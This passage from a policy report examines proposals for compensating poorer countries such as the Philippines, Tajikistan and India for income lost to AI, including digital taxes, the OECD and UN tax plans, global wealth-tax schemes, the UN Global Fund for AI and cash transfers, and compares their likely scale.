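Both taxes apply to sales, regardless of the seller's costs. A 5 per cent tax takes a sixth of the profit of a company with a 30 per cent margin, but more than all the profit of a company with a 4 per cent margin. The United Nations' *Tax Treatment of Payments for Digital Services* (2020) drafted an alternative for automated digital services, which is now in the UN's model treaty. The customer's country multiplies the seller's local revenue by its profit margin and taxes 30 per cent of the result. If the seller's margin is 30 per cent, $90,000 of the bank's $1 million is taxable, and a 25 per cent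 tax raises $22,500. An AI company that makes a loss would pay nothing.

The model is not legally binding by itself. Eversheds Sutherland's *First to finish* points out that a country can write such a tax into its own law, but existing treaties take precedence until both sides renegotiate them.

Customers may end up paying the tax. Many contracts include a "gross-up" clause, which guarantees the seller a fixed amount after tax. Under such a clause, the bank would have to pay about $1,053,000 so that the AI company still received $1 million. The National Foreign Trade Council, a group of large American companies, makes this argument in *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol on the Taxation of Income* (2026). It also cites a study, commissioned by a business lobby, which found that lost trade and investment would cancel out the revenue from a similar tax. The point about gross-up clauses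 is sound, but the study's sponsor had an interest in its result. Sellers have less reason to raise prices if their home country lets them deduct the foreign tax from their tax bill there.

For the Philippines, the larger problem is that these taxes apply only to AI that people and companies in the Philippines buy. In the $10 million contract, the buyer, the seller and the customers asking the questions are all in the United States, so the Philippine government would collect nothing from the software that replaced the contact centre, however heavily it taxed Philippine banks' AI subscriptions.

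It could even make matters worse. If the Manila firm kept the contract and bought the AI itself, it would have to withhold the tax as a local customer. The retailer could avoid the tax by subscribing directly, which would give it another reason to drop the Manila firm.

### The OECD's plan to reallocate profits

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, led the main attempt to change the rule on physical presence. More than 130 countries agreed to the plan in principle in October 2021. One part, known as Amount A, would cover groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10 per cent. Countries where these groups make sales could tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

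An AI company with $50 billion in sales and $15 billion in profit has $10 billion in profit above a 10 per cent margin, and other countries could tax $2.5 billion of it. If the Philippines accounted for 0.5 per cent of the company's sales, it could tax $12.5 million of that profit and collect about $3 million at a 25 per cent rate. The retailer's subscription would still count as an American sale.

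The whole plan would have raised $17 billion to $32 billion a year, according to VATupdate's *OECD Publishes Multilateral Treaty to Replace National Digital Services Taxes* (2023), with poorer countries gaining most. In exchange, countries would have had to give up their digital services taxes. Even $32 billion is less than 5 per cent of the remittances that low- and middle-income countries receive.

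The plan has failed in that form. The OECD published a treaty text in October 2023, but Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention* notes that Brazil, Colombia and India still disagreed with parts of it. Governments missed a June 2024 deadline for a final agreement. The United States withdrew in 2025, which in the view of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) effectively ended the negotiations. After more than a decade of work on the subject, the countries involved have started a new "dialogue" on taxing the digital economy instead of reviving the treaty. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reports that the G7 governments expect it to produce only a "shared understanding" of the problem by the end of 2026.

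### The UN tax convention

Developing countries have taken the question to the UN, where they hold a majority. Governments are negotiating a framework convention on tax and two protocols, one on cross-border services. They are due to send the final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026).

The first full draft of the services protocol came out on 20 July 2026. It would let a country tax payments for services, up to a maximum rate, even if the seller has no office there. Sellers could choose to pay tax on their profit instead. For automated digital services, including cloud computing, a country's right to tax would depend on where the consumers and end users are and where the user data comes from. The users in the example are American shoppers, so it would be hard for a Philippine negotiator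 to claim a share of the tax on the grounds that AI systems learned the job from transcripts of Manila agents' chats.

The maximum tax rates are still blank. Lyla Latif's *Submission Related to Workstream 1* (2026), written for the University of Nairobi's Committee on Fiscal Studies, proposes 5 per cent for automated digital services and 12 per cent for professional services.

The protocol could hurt countries that export office work. If an Australian insurer paid the Manila firm the $10 million, Australia could tax the payment at 12 per cent because the payer is Australian. The firm would owe Australia $1.2 million out of a profit of $1.5 million. The Philippines would have to credit that tax against its own, but only up to the $300,000 it charges on the profit. The firm would lose most of its profit, and the Philippines would collect no tax on it. Choosing to be taxed on profit instead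 would reduce these losses, if the rules for that option worked.

Much therefore depends on which country counts as the source of the income. The Philippines keeps its claim to tax the income if the country where people do the work comes first, but not if the payer's or consumer's country does. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators broadly want to prevent overlapping claims but have not agreed on the order. India, a large exporter of services, wants to improve the option to pay tax on profit.

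Existing tax treaties are another obstacle. *The UN Tax Convention Draft Protocol on Cross-Border Services*, an analysis by the tax research centre ICTD, finds that they cover 81 per cent of the world's cross-border services by value, but only 11 per cent of the services low-income countries import. If the protocol left these treaties unchanged, it would have little effect outside the poorest countries. Some of the poorest may also hesitate to join, because without treaties they can already tax these services at any rate they choose.

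At the August session in New York, European governments wanted each country to choose which of its treaties the protocol would override. The African Group, which represents 54 countries, rejected that. It also defended taxing gross payments, because its members lack the means to audit foreign companies' profits. If countries can't reach consensus, they will decide by simple majority, though countries could still refuse to join a protocol adopted that way. Tax Justice Network's *Fifth Session Summary Report* (2026) recounts that some European delegates were angry enough about the voting rule to sit out part of an afternoon.

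The next session opened in Nairobi on 30 November with a revised draft of the main convention. Countries' positions had barely changed by the end of the first week. Ireland, speaking for all 27 EU members, called for optional protocols and for a convention that complements existing arrangements, according to Tax Justice Network's running log of the talks, *UN tax convention* (2025).

### US opposition and retaliation

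The United States has walked out of the UN negotiations. ICTD notes that this weakens the incentive for big service exporters to sign the protocol, because many of them buy more services from the United States than they sell to it and would have gained from sharing taxing rights with it. The United States is also home to most of the companies that other governments want to tax. A country that signed could still tax an American AI company's local sales, but the United States would have no duty under the protocol to credit the tax.

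The US government also threatens countries that act alone. In March 2026 a senior US Treasury official, Rebecca Burch, said the government was open to talks but willing to take action against countries with digital services taxes, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Such pressure has worked before on Canada, which dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Human Rights Watch reports that Kenya faces similar pressure.

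Small countries give in because a retaliatory tariff can cost them far more than a digital tax raises. If a country exports $10 billion of goods to the United States, and Washington adds a 5 per cent tariff in response to a digital tax, the tariff comes to $500 million a year. The country's exporters would probably bear a good part of that. By comparison, Kenya's digital taxes raised $12 million.

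### Taxes on computing power or AI output

A government could instead tax AI itself, based on the computing it uses or what it produces. Human Rights Watch reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both suggested higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI.

A tax on computing power would depend on how long the chips in a data centre run, how many calculations they perform or how much electricity they use. Suppose renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the tax is 20 cents an hour. If computing makes up 30 cents of the $0.99 that the retailer pays per query, the tax adds 3 cents, or about $100,000 a year on the whole contract. The country with the data centre collects the tax, and it is rarely one that has lost call centres. An hourly tax also raises less per query with each generation of chips, because faster chips answer more queries an hour.

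A tax on output could be charged per token, the fragment of text in which language models read and write. Tokens are easy to count but hard to compare, since one model may need ten times as many as another for the same answer. Taxing the revenue from AI avoids this problem, but a company that sells AI as one feature of a larger software package can claim that little of the price is for AI. Unlike these two taxes on sales, a tax on computing would reach a retailer that runs a freely available model on its own machines.

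AI companies can avoid some of these taxes without spending years building a new data centre, because they can send queries to existing servers in another country in a fraction of a second. A tax on sales where the customer lives is harder to avoid, because companies can't move their customers. The United States would then collect the retailer's tax again.

If every AI seller pays the tax, sellers will probably pass most of it on to customers, at least where customers have no cheap alternative. Some of those customers are in poor countries. A Kenyan clinic that uses an American AI service, for example, would help pay an American computing tax.

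A tax small enough for customers to accept would not save the jobs in Manila. In the earlier comparison, an AI answer cost the client $1.39, including an allowance for mistakes, and an answer from a person abroad cost $3. To make the offshore worker cheaper, the tax would have to exceed $1.61 per query, which is more than the price of the AI service. The argument for such a tax therefore depends on the revenue it would raise, and the Philippines would receive none of it unless a treaty granted it a share.

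### The Global Justice Fund

The most ambitious plan for sending tax revenue abroad would have a new world body tax the rich directly. In *The Global Justice Platform*, Bothe, Chancel and colleagues (2026), including the French economist Thomas Piketty, propose a Global Justice Fund to pay for climate investment, education and health. The proposal is not about AI, but the tax would apply to AI fortunes along with all others.

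The fund would tax wealth and income annually, on top of national taxes. The table shows both schedules. Each rate applies to a person's whole wealth or income, and rates rise in a straight line between the points shown.

| Wealth per adult | Tax, % of wealth | Income per adult, after national taxes | Tax, % of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.1 million | 0 | €149,000 | 0 |
| €2.2 million | 1 | €213,000 | 5 |
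| €5.5 million | 3 | €426,000 | 20 |
| €11 million | 5 | €1.1 million | 40 |
| €55 million | 10 | €2.2 million | 50 |
| €110 million | 15 | €11 million | 70 |
| €550 million or more | 20 | €22 million | 80 |
| | | €110 million or more | 90 |

Someone with €8.25 million, halfway between the third and fourth points, would pay 4 per cent, or €330,000 a year. About 1.3 per cent of the world's people would owe wealth tax in 2026. Between 2026 and 2035, the wealth tax would raise an average of 6.7 per cent of world GDP a year and the income tax 4 per cent, compared with less than 0.3 per cent for all development aid now.

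The wealth tax would usually exceed a billionaire's income, so billionaires would have to sell shares or hand them over. Much of the early revenue would build up a world sovereign fund, which by about 2035 would own assets worth 60 per cent of world GDP, or a tenth of the world's capital. As large fortunes shrink, the fund's investment income would replace the tax revenue. Because owners would supply shares as tax, this approach solves a problem with the funds that would buy AI shares for poorer countries.

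The fund would pay whatever it does not reinvest to governments as "country dividends", with every country receiving the same amount per inhabitant. Between 2030 and 2060 this would be around €1,500 per person a year, adjusted for differences in purchasing power. Over the century the dividends would average 8.8 per cent of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2 per cent in North America and Oceania. Budgets would need the approval of 55 per cent of countries with 60 per cent of the world's people.

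Unlike a tax on AI companies, a wealth tax would also reach the $6.7 million that the retailer saves on the $10 million contract, because higher profits raise the value of the retailer's shares. It would not cover shares owned by people of ordinary means, for example through pension funds.

The plan's weakness is its scale. Bothe and colleagues cite as precedent the taxes that followed the world wars, when Germany took up to 50 per cent of the largest fortunes and Japan 90 per cent. But those were one-off taxes, and each country levied its own. The researchers expect "fierce political opposition" to their plan, and not only from the very rich. They argue that it could work under certain conditions without the United States or China. With rates a tenth as high, the fund could pay for only about a tenth as much.

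### The Sustainable Union

A smaller plan leaves most of the money with national governments. Fabre, Arezki and colleagues (2026), in *An international plan for sustainable development*, propose a "Sustainable Union" of willing countries that would adopt the same minimum taxes:

| Tax | Rate |
|---|---|
| Wealth above $5 million | 2% a year |
| Wealth above $100 million | a further 3% a year |
| Trades in shares and bonds | 0.1% |
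| Trades in derivatives | 0.01% |
| Company profits | at least 21% |
| Carbon dioxide | $10 a tonne at first |
| Shipping fuel and aviation fuel | $100 and $300 a tonne |

If every country joined, the taxes would raise about $3.4 trillion a year, including $2.1 trillion from wealth. The estimate allows for 20 per cent evasion of the wealth taxes and a 10 per cent fall in asset prices.

Each country would pay 1 per cent of its gross national income (GNI) into a common pool and receive a share in proportion to its population. As a percentage of a country's own income, its net gain is

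1% × (world average income per person / its own income per person − 1)

A country with a third of the average income pays in 1 per cent and receives 3 per cent. Half the revenue from the 3 per cent wealth tax would also go to countries whose income per person is below twice the world average, with more for the poorer ones. Together these transfers would move $768 billion a year from richer countries to poorer ones, slightly more than migrants send home. Pakistan would receive 11.6 per cent of its GNI, Kenya 7.4 per cent, India 6.3 per cent and the Philippines 3.2 per cent. The money could pay for public services, social protection and infrastructure.

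The Philippines exports business and computer services worth more than 5 per cent of its GDP, so the transfer would equal less than two thirds of those exports. The transfer would also barely grow if the country lost call centres, because the pool compensates countries for being poor. If the country's income fell by $1 billion, its payment into the pool would fall by $10 million and its receipts would stay almost the same.

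Fabre and colleagues don't expect the United States to join soon, though they think states such as California might. On their figures, the United States would pay a net 1.3 per cent of its GNI, roughly $360 billion, or nearly half of all the transfers. They also suggest halving Europe's contribution if the United States and Japan stay out. If the other rich countries also halved their contributions, the transfers might drop to around $200 billion.

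The Union would try to recover some of this as a "tax collector of last resort". Suppose a Californian who controls an AI company is worth $10 billion and the United States does not apply the 3 per cent tax, leaving $297 million a year uncollected. If 40 per cent of the company's business is inside the Union, the Union would demand the same share of the missing tax, about $119 million, and retaliate against the company or its owner if neither paid. The rule would give the Union a claim on AI wealth without American consent, but the United States has threatened retaliation over much smaller taxes.

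Fabre and colleagues respond to doubts about political feasibility by citing surveys. In one, 69 per cent of Americans and 84 per cent of Europeans supported a global tax on millionaires to fund poorer countries. But people can support a tax in a survey and still vote for a party that opposes it, and Fabre and colleagues concede that such international cooperation is unlikely in the short term.

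## International funds and access to AI

The tax plans would give governments money to spend as they choose. The UN has proposed a much smaller fund, which would mainly buy computing power, data and training for the countries that have the least.

### The Global Fund for AI

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert panel formed in 2023, proposed a fund in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The fund would collect donations from governments and private groups to "put a floor under the AI divide", as GZERO Media summarised it. Governments then asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, how to pay for it. They wanted only voluntary options, according to the UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*.

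Guterres replied in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the money would help the least prepared countries acquire some computing power, usable data, trained people and existing models that local developers can adapt. It would also help them write a national AI strategy, which 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

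Most of the first recipients would probably be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. There are 92 of these, so an even split of $3 billion would give each about $33 million. Tajikistan would lose that much in about three weeks if a tenth of the migrants who send it money from Russia stopped. The Philippines, India and Honduras are in none of the three groups.

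Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. The UN also suggests that large technology companies donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, though they could stop at any time. At the higher rate, raising the AI fund's upper target of $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. One of the UN's models, a charge on airline tickets, has raised more than $2.5 billion for health programmes since 2006, which is still less than the AI fund's upper target.

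Donor governments could also make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years and sell bonds against them to raise the money sooner, as they have done for vaccines. Or a creditor could cancel a debt if the borrower invests the same amount in AI. A country that owes $100 million would spend that amount on servers and training instead of repaying the debt. It would have little extra money for anything else, and many of the dollars would still leave the country to pay for imported servers.

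A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would run the fund, and independent experts would assess projects. Some grants would depend on milestones, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The milestones would measure AI capacity, so a country could meet all of them even if no displaced workers found jobs.

The fund has no public pledges so far. After submitting his report, Guterres said he would soon begin consultations on setting it up. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. Global Issues' *Guterres: AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026) reports that in July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. The fund had not opened by early December. The UN's tracker lists only one milestone, the submission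 of the financing report, and marks it as completed.

American support looks unlikely. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). American companies could still donate, but their government would give them little encouragement.

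A related network of training centres has made more progress. Fudan University, which hosts its Chinese member, reports in *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立* (2026) that the network opened in Geneva in July 2026 with members from 19 countries and organisations, and that the members plan joint courses and wider access to computing and data.

### Sharing AI without spreading its dangers

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) combines three aims: redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

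Technology transfer can conflict with limits on dangerous capabilities, because the same system can do good or harm. An AI agent that helps a Nepali bank find and fix flaws in its software could also help a thief find them. Wiaterek and Snoeij give this dual use as a reason governments restrict sharing.

The conflict is milder when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account. If it hands over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can't take the weights back.

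But a provider's ability to cut off customers also makes access unreliable. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a set of proposals to the G7 governments by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, warns that a few providers can restrict or withdraw access, and calls for enforceable guarantees. An unconditional guarantee would stop providers from cutting off thieves as well as banks. A workable guarantee would have to list the grounds for cutting a customer off, and probably let someone other than the provider judge disputes.

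UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Wider access could therefore increase the danger unless developers first improve the protections in those languages.

ICT4Peace (2026) argues that binding limits on extreme AI risks won't attract broad support unless the same agreement also provides access to AI. It cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. The argument is good on what poorer countries will sign but weaker on enforcement. Inspectors can discover missing nuclear fuel by counting the rods, but they can't detect a copied model this way because the original stays in place.

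Redistributing money avoids the conflict almost entirely, since a family in Honduras can't do much damage to a bank with $300.

### Computing power and cheaper models

Most current proposals offer computing power or access to models rather than money. Dennis and colleagues at GovAI describe both as forms of benefit sharing. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Bioni and colleagues want the G7 to build a shared computing cluster for public-interest research and to spend more on small, open models for fields such as health and education.

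The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggests that India host a public hub with open models, datasets in many languages and credits for computing time. At $2 an hour per chip, $1 million in credits would run 57 chips for a year. A university could use that to adapt an open model to a local language, for example. Chips are less useful without reliable power and engineers, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that simply reserving them for poorer countries is usually not the best approach for now.

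The initiative also recommends two methods from medicine. Patent pools let owners license their inventions together, which makes the inventions easier to use. Differentiated licensing lets poorer countries pay less. The UN similarly suggests that companies provide AI services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and talent.

Discounts on AI could hurt the workers they are supposed to help. The Manila firm in the earlier example bought 76 answers from Fin for about $75. At half price it would save another $38, which would give it more reason to replace its staff. An American retailer might also route its purchases through Manila to get the discount. To prevent this, sellers would have to limit low prices to local uses, such as a Philippine clinic or school.

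### AI built for poorer countries

Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for development at UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, argues that access to existing systems is not enough. In an essay for the Windfall Trust, Klinova calls for "pro-development AI", built with and by people in poorer countries for problems that markets neglect. For example, the owner of a drug-discovery system may never use it on diseases of the poor, because drug companies have long found those diseases unprofitable.

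Klinova also doubts that cheaper goods or shared profits would be enough. Smartphones have become common even in villages where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation. Redistribution depends on powerful companies and governments remaining willing to share, even if they no longer need the recipients' labour.

Klinova's case for developing new kinds of AI depends on how capable AI becomes. If it can soon do nearly all economically useful work, poorer countries will mainly need access, a share of the wealth and someone to apply the technology to their problems. If it remains much better at some tasks than others, they will also need capabilities that few companies are building. Many people in these countries work in informal services such as street trading, where Klinova thinks language models are unlikely to raise productivity much.

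AI in late 2026 is already close enough to the first case in office work that special models for clerks in poorer countries would add little, but Klinova's argument still holds for street traders and small farmers. The UN panel's brief gives it some support, reporting documented benefits from AI designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture. But better health care does not replace a lost wage, and Klinova says cheaper goods would be of limited help if AI undermined job growth.

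### From access to a new wage

A contact-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to AI usually has access to AI already. Suppose she earned $500 a month and a subscription costs $20. Even if someone else paid for the subscription, she would still have to learn to do something with AI that people will pay for, find customers, and charge enough to live on while competing with people who have the same software. She would have to do all this before her savings ran out.

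Foreign companies are the obvious customers, but her old client has just switched to AI and can buy more of it directly. She could instead keep the books of small local shops for $10 a month each. To earn $500 after paying for the subscription, she would need 52 shops.

One worker might find that many shops. But if a tenth of the Philippines' 1.68 million contact-centre workers lost their jobs and tried the same thing, they would need about 8.7 million shops, several times the number of registered businesses in the country. They would drive down the price long before they reached that number, as Bangladeshi freelancers say has happened with logos. The shops would also pay in pesos, so the country would not recover the dollars it used to earn.

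Some workers would find jobs at companies that use AI to expand. But those companies would also need customers, credit and a reason to hire people, which an AI subscription does not provide.

Access would do even less for a family in Nepal. Suppose a cook in Abu Dhabi sent home $3,300 a year, the world average per migrant, and then lost his job. He couldn't do the same work in his village, because AI can't bring hotel guests there. His family could use AI to get advice about their farm, if they are online (a third of the world's people are not) and the model works well in their language. If the advice raised the value of a $600 crop by a fifth, they would gain $120 a year, less than 4 per cent of what they had lost. The children might benefit more in the long run from better schooling or health care, but the family would need to buy food in the meantime.

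### Paying people directly

Replacing $500 a month for those 168,000 contact-centre workers would cost about $1 billion a year. The Global Fund's full $3 billion would cover this for about three years, with nothing left for anyone else.

Some of the strongest evidence on cash payments comes from Kenya. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied 653 villages there. A charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in randomly chosen villages, and the payments were worth over 15 per cent of the local economy. Recipients spent more and owned more, and households that received nothing also benefited because local businesses sold more. Prices barely rose. Each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

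*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports another Kenyan trial, which compared three ways of paying adults in different villages: small monthly payments for two years, the same payments with the expectation that they would last 12 years, and a lump sum. Villagers promised 12 years of income did not work less overall, though some moved from wage jobs to self-employment. Lump sums helped local businesses much more than two years of small payments worth the same amount.

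Both trials gave extra money to poor villagers, whereas payments for losses from AI would replace income that families had already planned to spend. A laid-off worker in Manila with a car loan may use the money to keep up the repayments. The benefit to the wider economy would also be smaller where families buy mostly imports, as many do in Tajikistan. But shops that lost customers because remittances fell could sell much more without raising prices.

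A fund could pay Nepali families through the same companies that used to deliver migrants' money. It could also give the money to Nepal's government as budget support. The central bank would keep the dollars, and the treasury would receive rupees to spend on schools, clinics or its own cash programmes. Both methods would give the country foreign currency to pay for imports, which free software does not provide.

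Budget support is also the more direct way to replace lost taxes, such as the $1.6 million a year that the Philippines lost in the earlier example of a $10 million contract. But it helps laid-off workers only if the government passes the money on to them. The main Philippine cash programme pays poor families if their children go to school and have health checks. A worker who has just lost a decently paid job would probably not be enrolled.

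*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a basic income to measure how much AI revenue a country could share, but stresses that public services, worker ownership or targeted help may sometimes be better than cash.

### Finding the people who lost income

A fund that compensates only people harmed by AI has to identify them. The former TTEC workers in the Philippines may never learn whether AI took over Verizon's calls. A school leaver whom no call centre will hire has no lost job to report. A family in Honduras would need evidence from an employer in Texas, and employers may blame AI for job cuts they made because of weak sales.

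The United States long ran a similar programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The Department of Labor had to certify that trade had caused the job losses before workers could receive benefits and training. Its investigators could at least consult import statistics, but customs offices do not record the queries that AI answers. The programme stopped accepting new petitions in 2022.

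Officials would often misjudge whether AI caused a layoff. Suppose AI caused 60 of 100 layoffs, and officials judge the cause correctly 70 per cent of the time. They would pay 42 of the 60 people who lost their jobs to AI and reject the other 18, but would also pay 12 of the 40 who lost their jobs for other reasons. Paying all 100 would cost almost twice as much but would leave nobody out. It would also help people who lost their income to a deportation or a cancelled contract and need the money just as much.

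A fund could avoid judging individual cases by paying a country whenever its remittances or service exports fell by a set amount, whatever the cause. But those totals can lag behind job losses. Nepal's remittances reached a record in 2026 while hiring for work abroad was collapsing, so a fund using this trigger would have paid nothing to the families of workers who had already lost their jobs.

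## How the sharing proposals compare

The main proposals for sharing AI's proceeds would base payments on profits, sales, personal wealth or a donor's decision, not on whether a country's migrants or outsourcing firms had lost work. The yearly amounts in the table come from the proposals' estimates or from earlier examples, and the start dates are rough judgements.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Likely amount per year | Who pays | Who receives | What enforces it | Earliest start | Status, December 2026 |
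|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Almost nothing now; $251 billion if one company earned $2.4 trillion | Companies that sign | Whoever the contract names | Courts | When a signatory passes the threshold | No known signatory |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board's decisions | At least $1 billion | The foundation | Research, jobs and safety projects | Its duties as a charity | Already paying | Grants so far mostly in the US |
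| Fund of AI shares | Dividends or share sales | $1 billion per $100 billion held | Whoever supplies the shares | The fund's members | Ownership | A year or two after someone supplies shares | Idea |
| Taxes on local AI sales | A sale to a local customer | $12 million for Kenya's digital taxes | Foreign sellers or their customers | The customer's country | National law | Already possible | In force in some countries, under US pressure |
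| OECD's Amount A | Profit above a 10% margin | $17–32 billion | The largest companies | Countries where they sell | Treaty | None in sight | Failed |
| UN services protocol | A payment for foreign services | Unknown, as the rates are blank | Foreign service firms | The payer's or user's country | Treaty | About 2029 | In negotiation, without the US |
| Tax on computing | Use of AI chips | Depends on the rate | Data centres | The country that hosts them | National law | A year or two after a vote | Idea |
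| Global Justice Fund | Large wealth or income | About $13 trillion | The richest 1% or so | Every country, per inhabitant | A new world body | 2030s | Researchers' plan |
| Sustainable Union | Membership | $768 billion, or perhaps $200 billion without the US | Richer members | Poorer members | Members' tax laws | About 2030 | Researchers' plan |
| Global Fund for AI | Approval of a grant | $0.25–1.5 billion | Voluntary donors | The least prepared countries | Nothing | 2027 | Not open |

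The proposals that could pay out soonest are mostly the smallest. The two that could transfer the most money need many governments to adopt new taxes together.

### What a tenth of the income would cost

If poorer countries lost a tenth of the remittances they received in 2025, they would lose about $73 billion a year. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion that year. India's exports of business and computer services come to at least 5 per cent of a GDP of about $4 trillion, or roughly $200 billion. Losing a tenth of all three would cost

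0.1 × ($728.6 billion + $40 billion + $200 billion) ≈ $97 billion a year

A tenth is a round number for testing the proposals, not a forecast. The countries' own loss would be closer to $91 billion if outsourcing firms send as much of their revenue abroad as the call-centre firm in the earlier example.

The Global Fund for AI would cover at most 1.5 per cent of the $97 billion loss. Amount A would have raised between a sixth and a third of it. A fund that paid out only dividends of 1 per cent would need $9.7 trillion of shares to cover the whole loss. The Sustainable Union would transfer about eight times the loss if every country joined, and about twice the loss in its smaller version.

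### AI companies' sales and profits

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The full $33.2 billion would cover about four months of the losses. Anthropic's run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion. At those rates, covering the losses would take 64 cents of every dollar the two companies bring in.

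That share could fall quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If the run rate grew tenfold from its present level, 6.4 per cent of it would be enough, although selling ten times as much AI would probably displace more workers too.

A claim on the developers' profits would raise much less for now. Anthropic has commitments of about $70.7 billion, nearly all for computing, due in the year from October 2026. Revenue at its October run rate would cover these and leave about $10 billion for staff and everything else. The suppliers earn far more, so a plan that covers only the companies that build AI models would miss much of the industry's profit. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made about $120 billion after tax in its financial year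 to January 2026, more than the whole $97 billion. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative schedule, Nvidia would have owed a few hundred million dollars at most.

The developers' shares are worth more than their profits would suggest, because investors expect those profits to grow. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $2.45 trillion. If both gave 5 per cent of their shares to a fund, it would hold about $122 billion. That would cover the losses for 15 months, if the fund could sell the shares without pushing down their price.

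### Tajikistan, the Philippines and India

The next table applies the same loss of a tenth of remittances, based on 2024 figures, to three countries. Tajikistan relies on one host country and exports few services, the Philippines depends on both remittances and foreign clients, and India receives large sums that make up a small share of its GDP. The Tajik figure for the Sustainable Union assumes the same share of national income as Pakistan's because the two countries have similar incomes per person.

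| | Tajikistan | Philippines | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss | $0.7 billion (4.8% of GDP) | $8 billion (1.7%) | $33 billion (0.8%) |
| Worldwide trust that pays out $250.8 billion equally | $0.3 billion | $3.5 billion | $44 billion |
| Sustainable Union, every country | $1.6 billion | $15 billion | $250 billion |
| Sustainable Union, smaller version | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | $65 billion |
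| Global Fund for AI, $3 billion split evenly | $0.03 billion, once | nothing at first | nothing at first |

Tajikistan would suffer the largest loss relative to its economy. As a landlocked country, it could be among the first to receive grants from the Global Fund for AI, perhaps in 2027. These grants would pay for computers and training, and would replace only about 5 per cent of one year's loss. Taxes on AI sales would bring in little because Tajik companies probably buy little AI. The full Sustainable Union would more than cover the loss, but it is very unlikely to start before 2030.

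The proposals suit the Philippines least. It is too well off to get priority from a fund aimed at the least developed countries, and it would gain less from the Sustainable Union, relative to its income, than Pakistan or India. If the UN services protocol took effect around 2029 and no other plan followed, Philippine outsourcing firms might pay more tax abroad while their government received almost nothing from AI companies.

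India would do well under any plan that pays per inhabitant. Even the smaller Sustainable Union would give it twice what it had lost, while Tajikistan and the Philippines would recover only about half of their losses. India also has a large enough market to raise money from AI sales on its own, though it abolished the last of its digital levies in 2025 during trade talks with the United States.

### Whether rich countries would pay

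Rich countries have made several similar promises before.

| Promise | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Development aid | 0.7% of national income, or about $470 billion in 2025 | 0.26%, or $174.3 billion |
| COVID-19 vaccines through COVAX | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | Just under 1 billion by then, nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 |
| Climate finance | $100 billion a year by 2020 | Over $100 billion from 2022, $136.7 billion in 2024 |
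| Climate loss-and-damage fund | About $800 million since 2023 | $474 million available by July 2026 |

The UN adopted the 0.7 per cent target in 1970. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded it in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The other donors' shortfall is far larger than the $97 billion. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent and accounted for three quarters of the total fall in aid. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall by a further 6.9 per cent in 2026, and to 0.21 per cent of donors' income by 2028.

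Vismara, Prieto-Curiel and Hayward (2026), in *Debt relief and remittances can offset foreign aid cuts for most countries*, estimate that the 2025 aid cuts cost 130 countries $25.9 billion. They calculate that remittances would rise if every working-age migrant sent money home, and that a tenth of this increase would make up the loss for half of the affected countries. But AI could reduce remittances. The same countries received $632.2 billion in remittances in 2024, so a fall of a tenth would cost them more than twice as much as the aid cuts.

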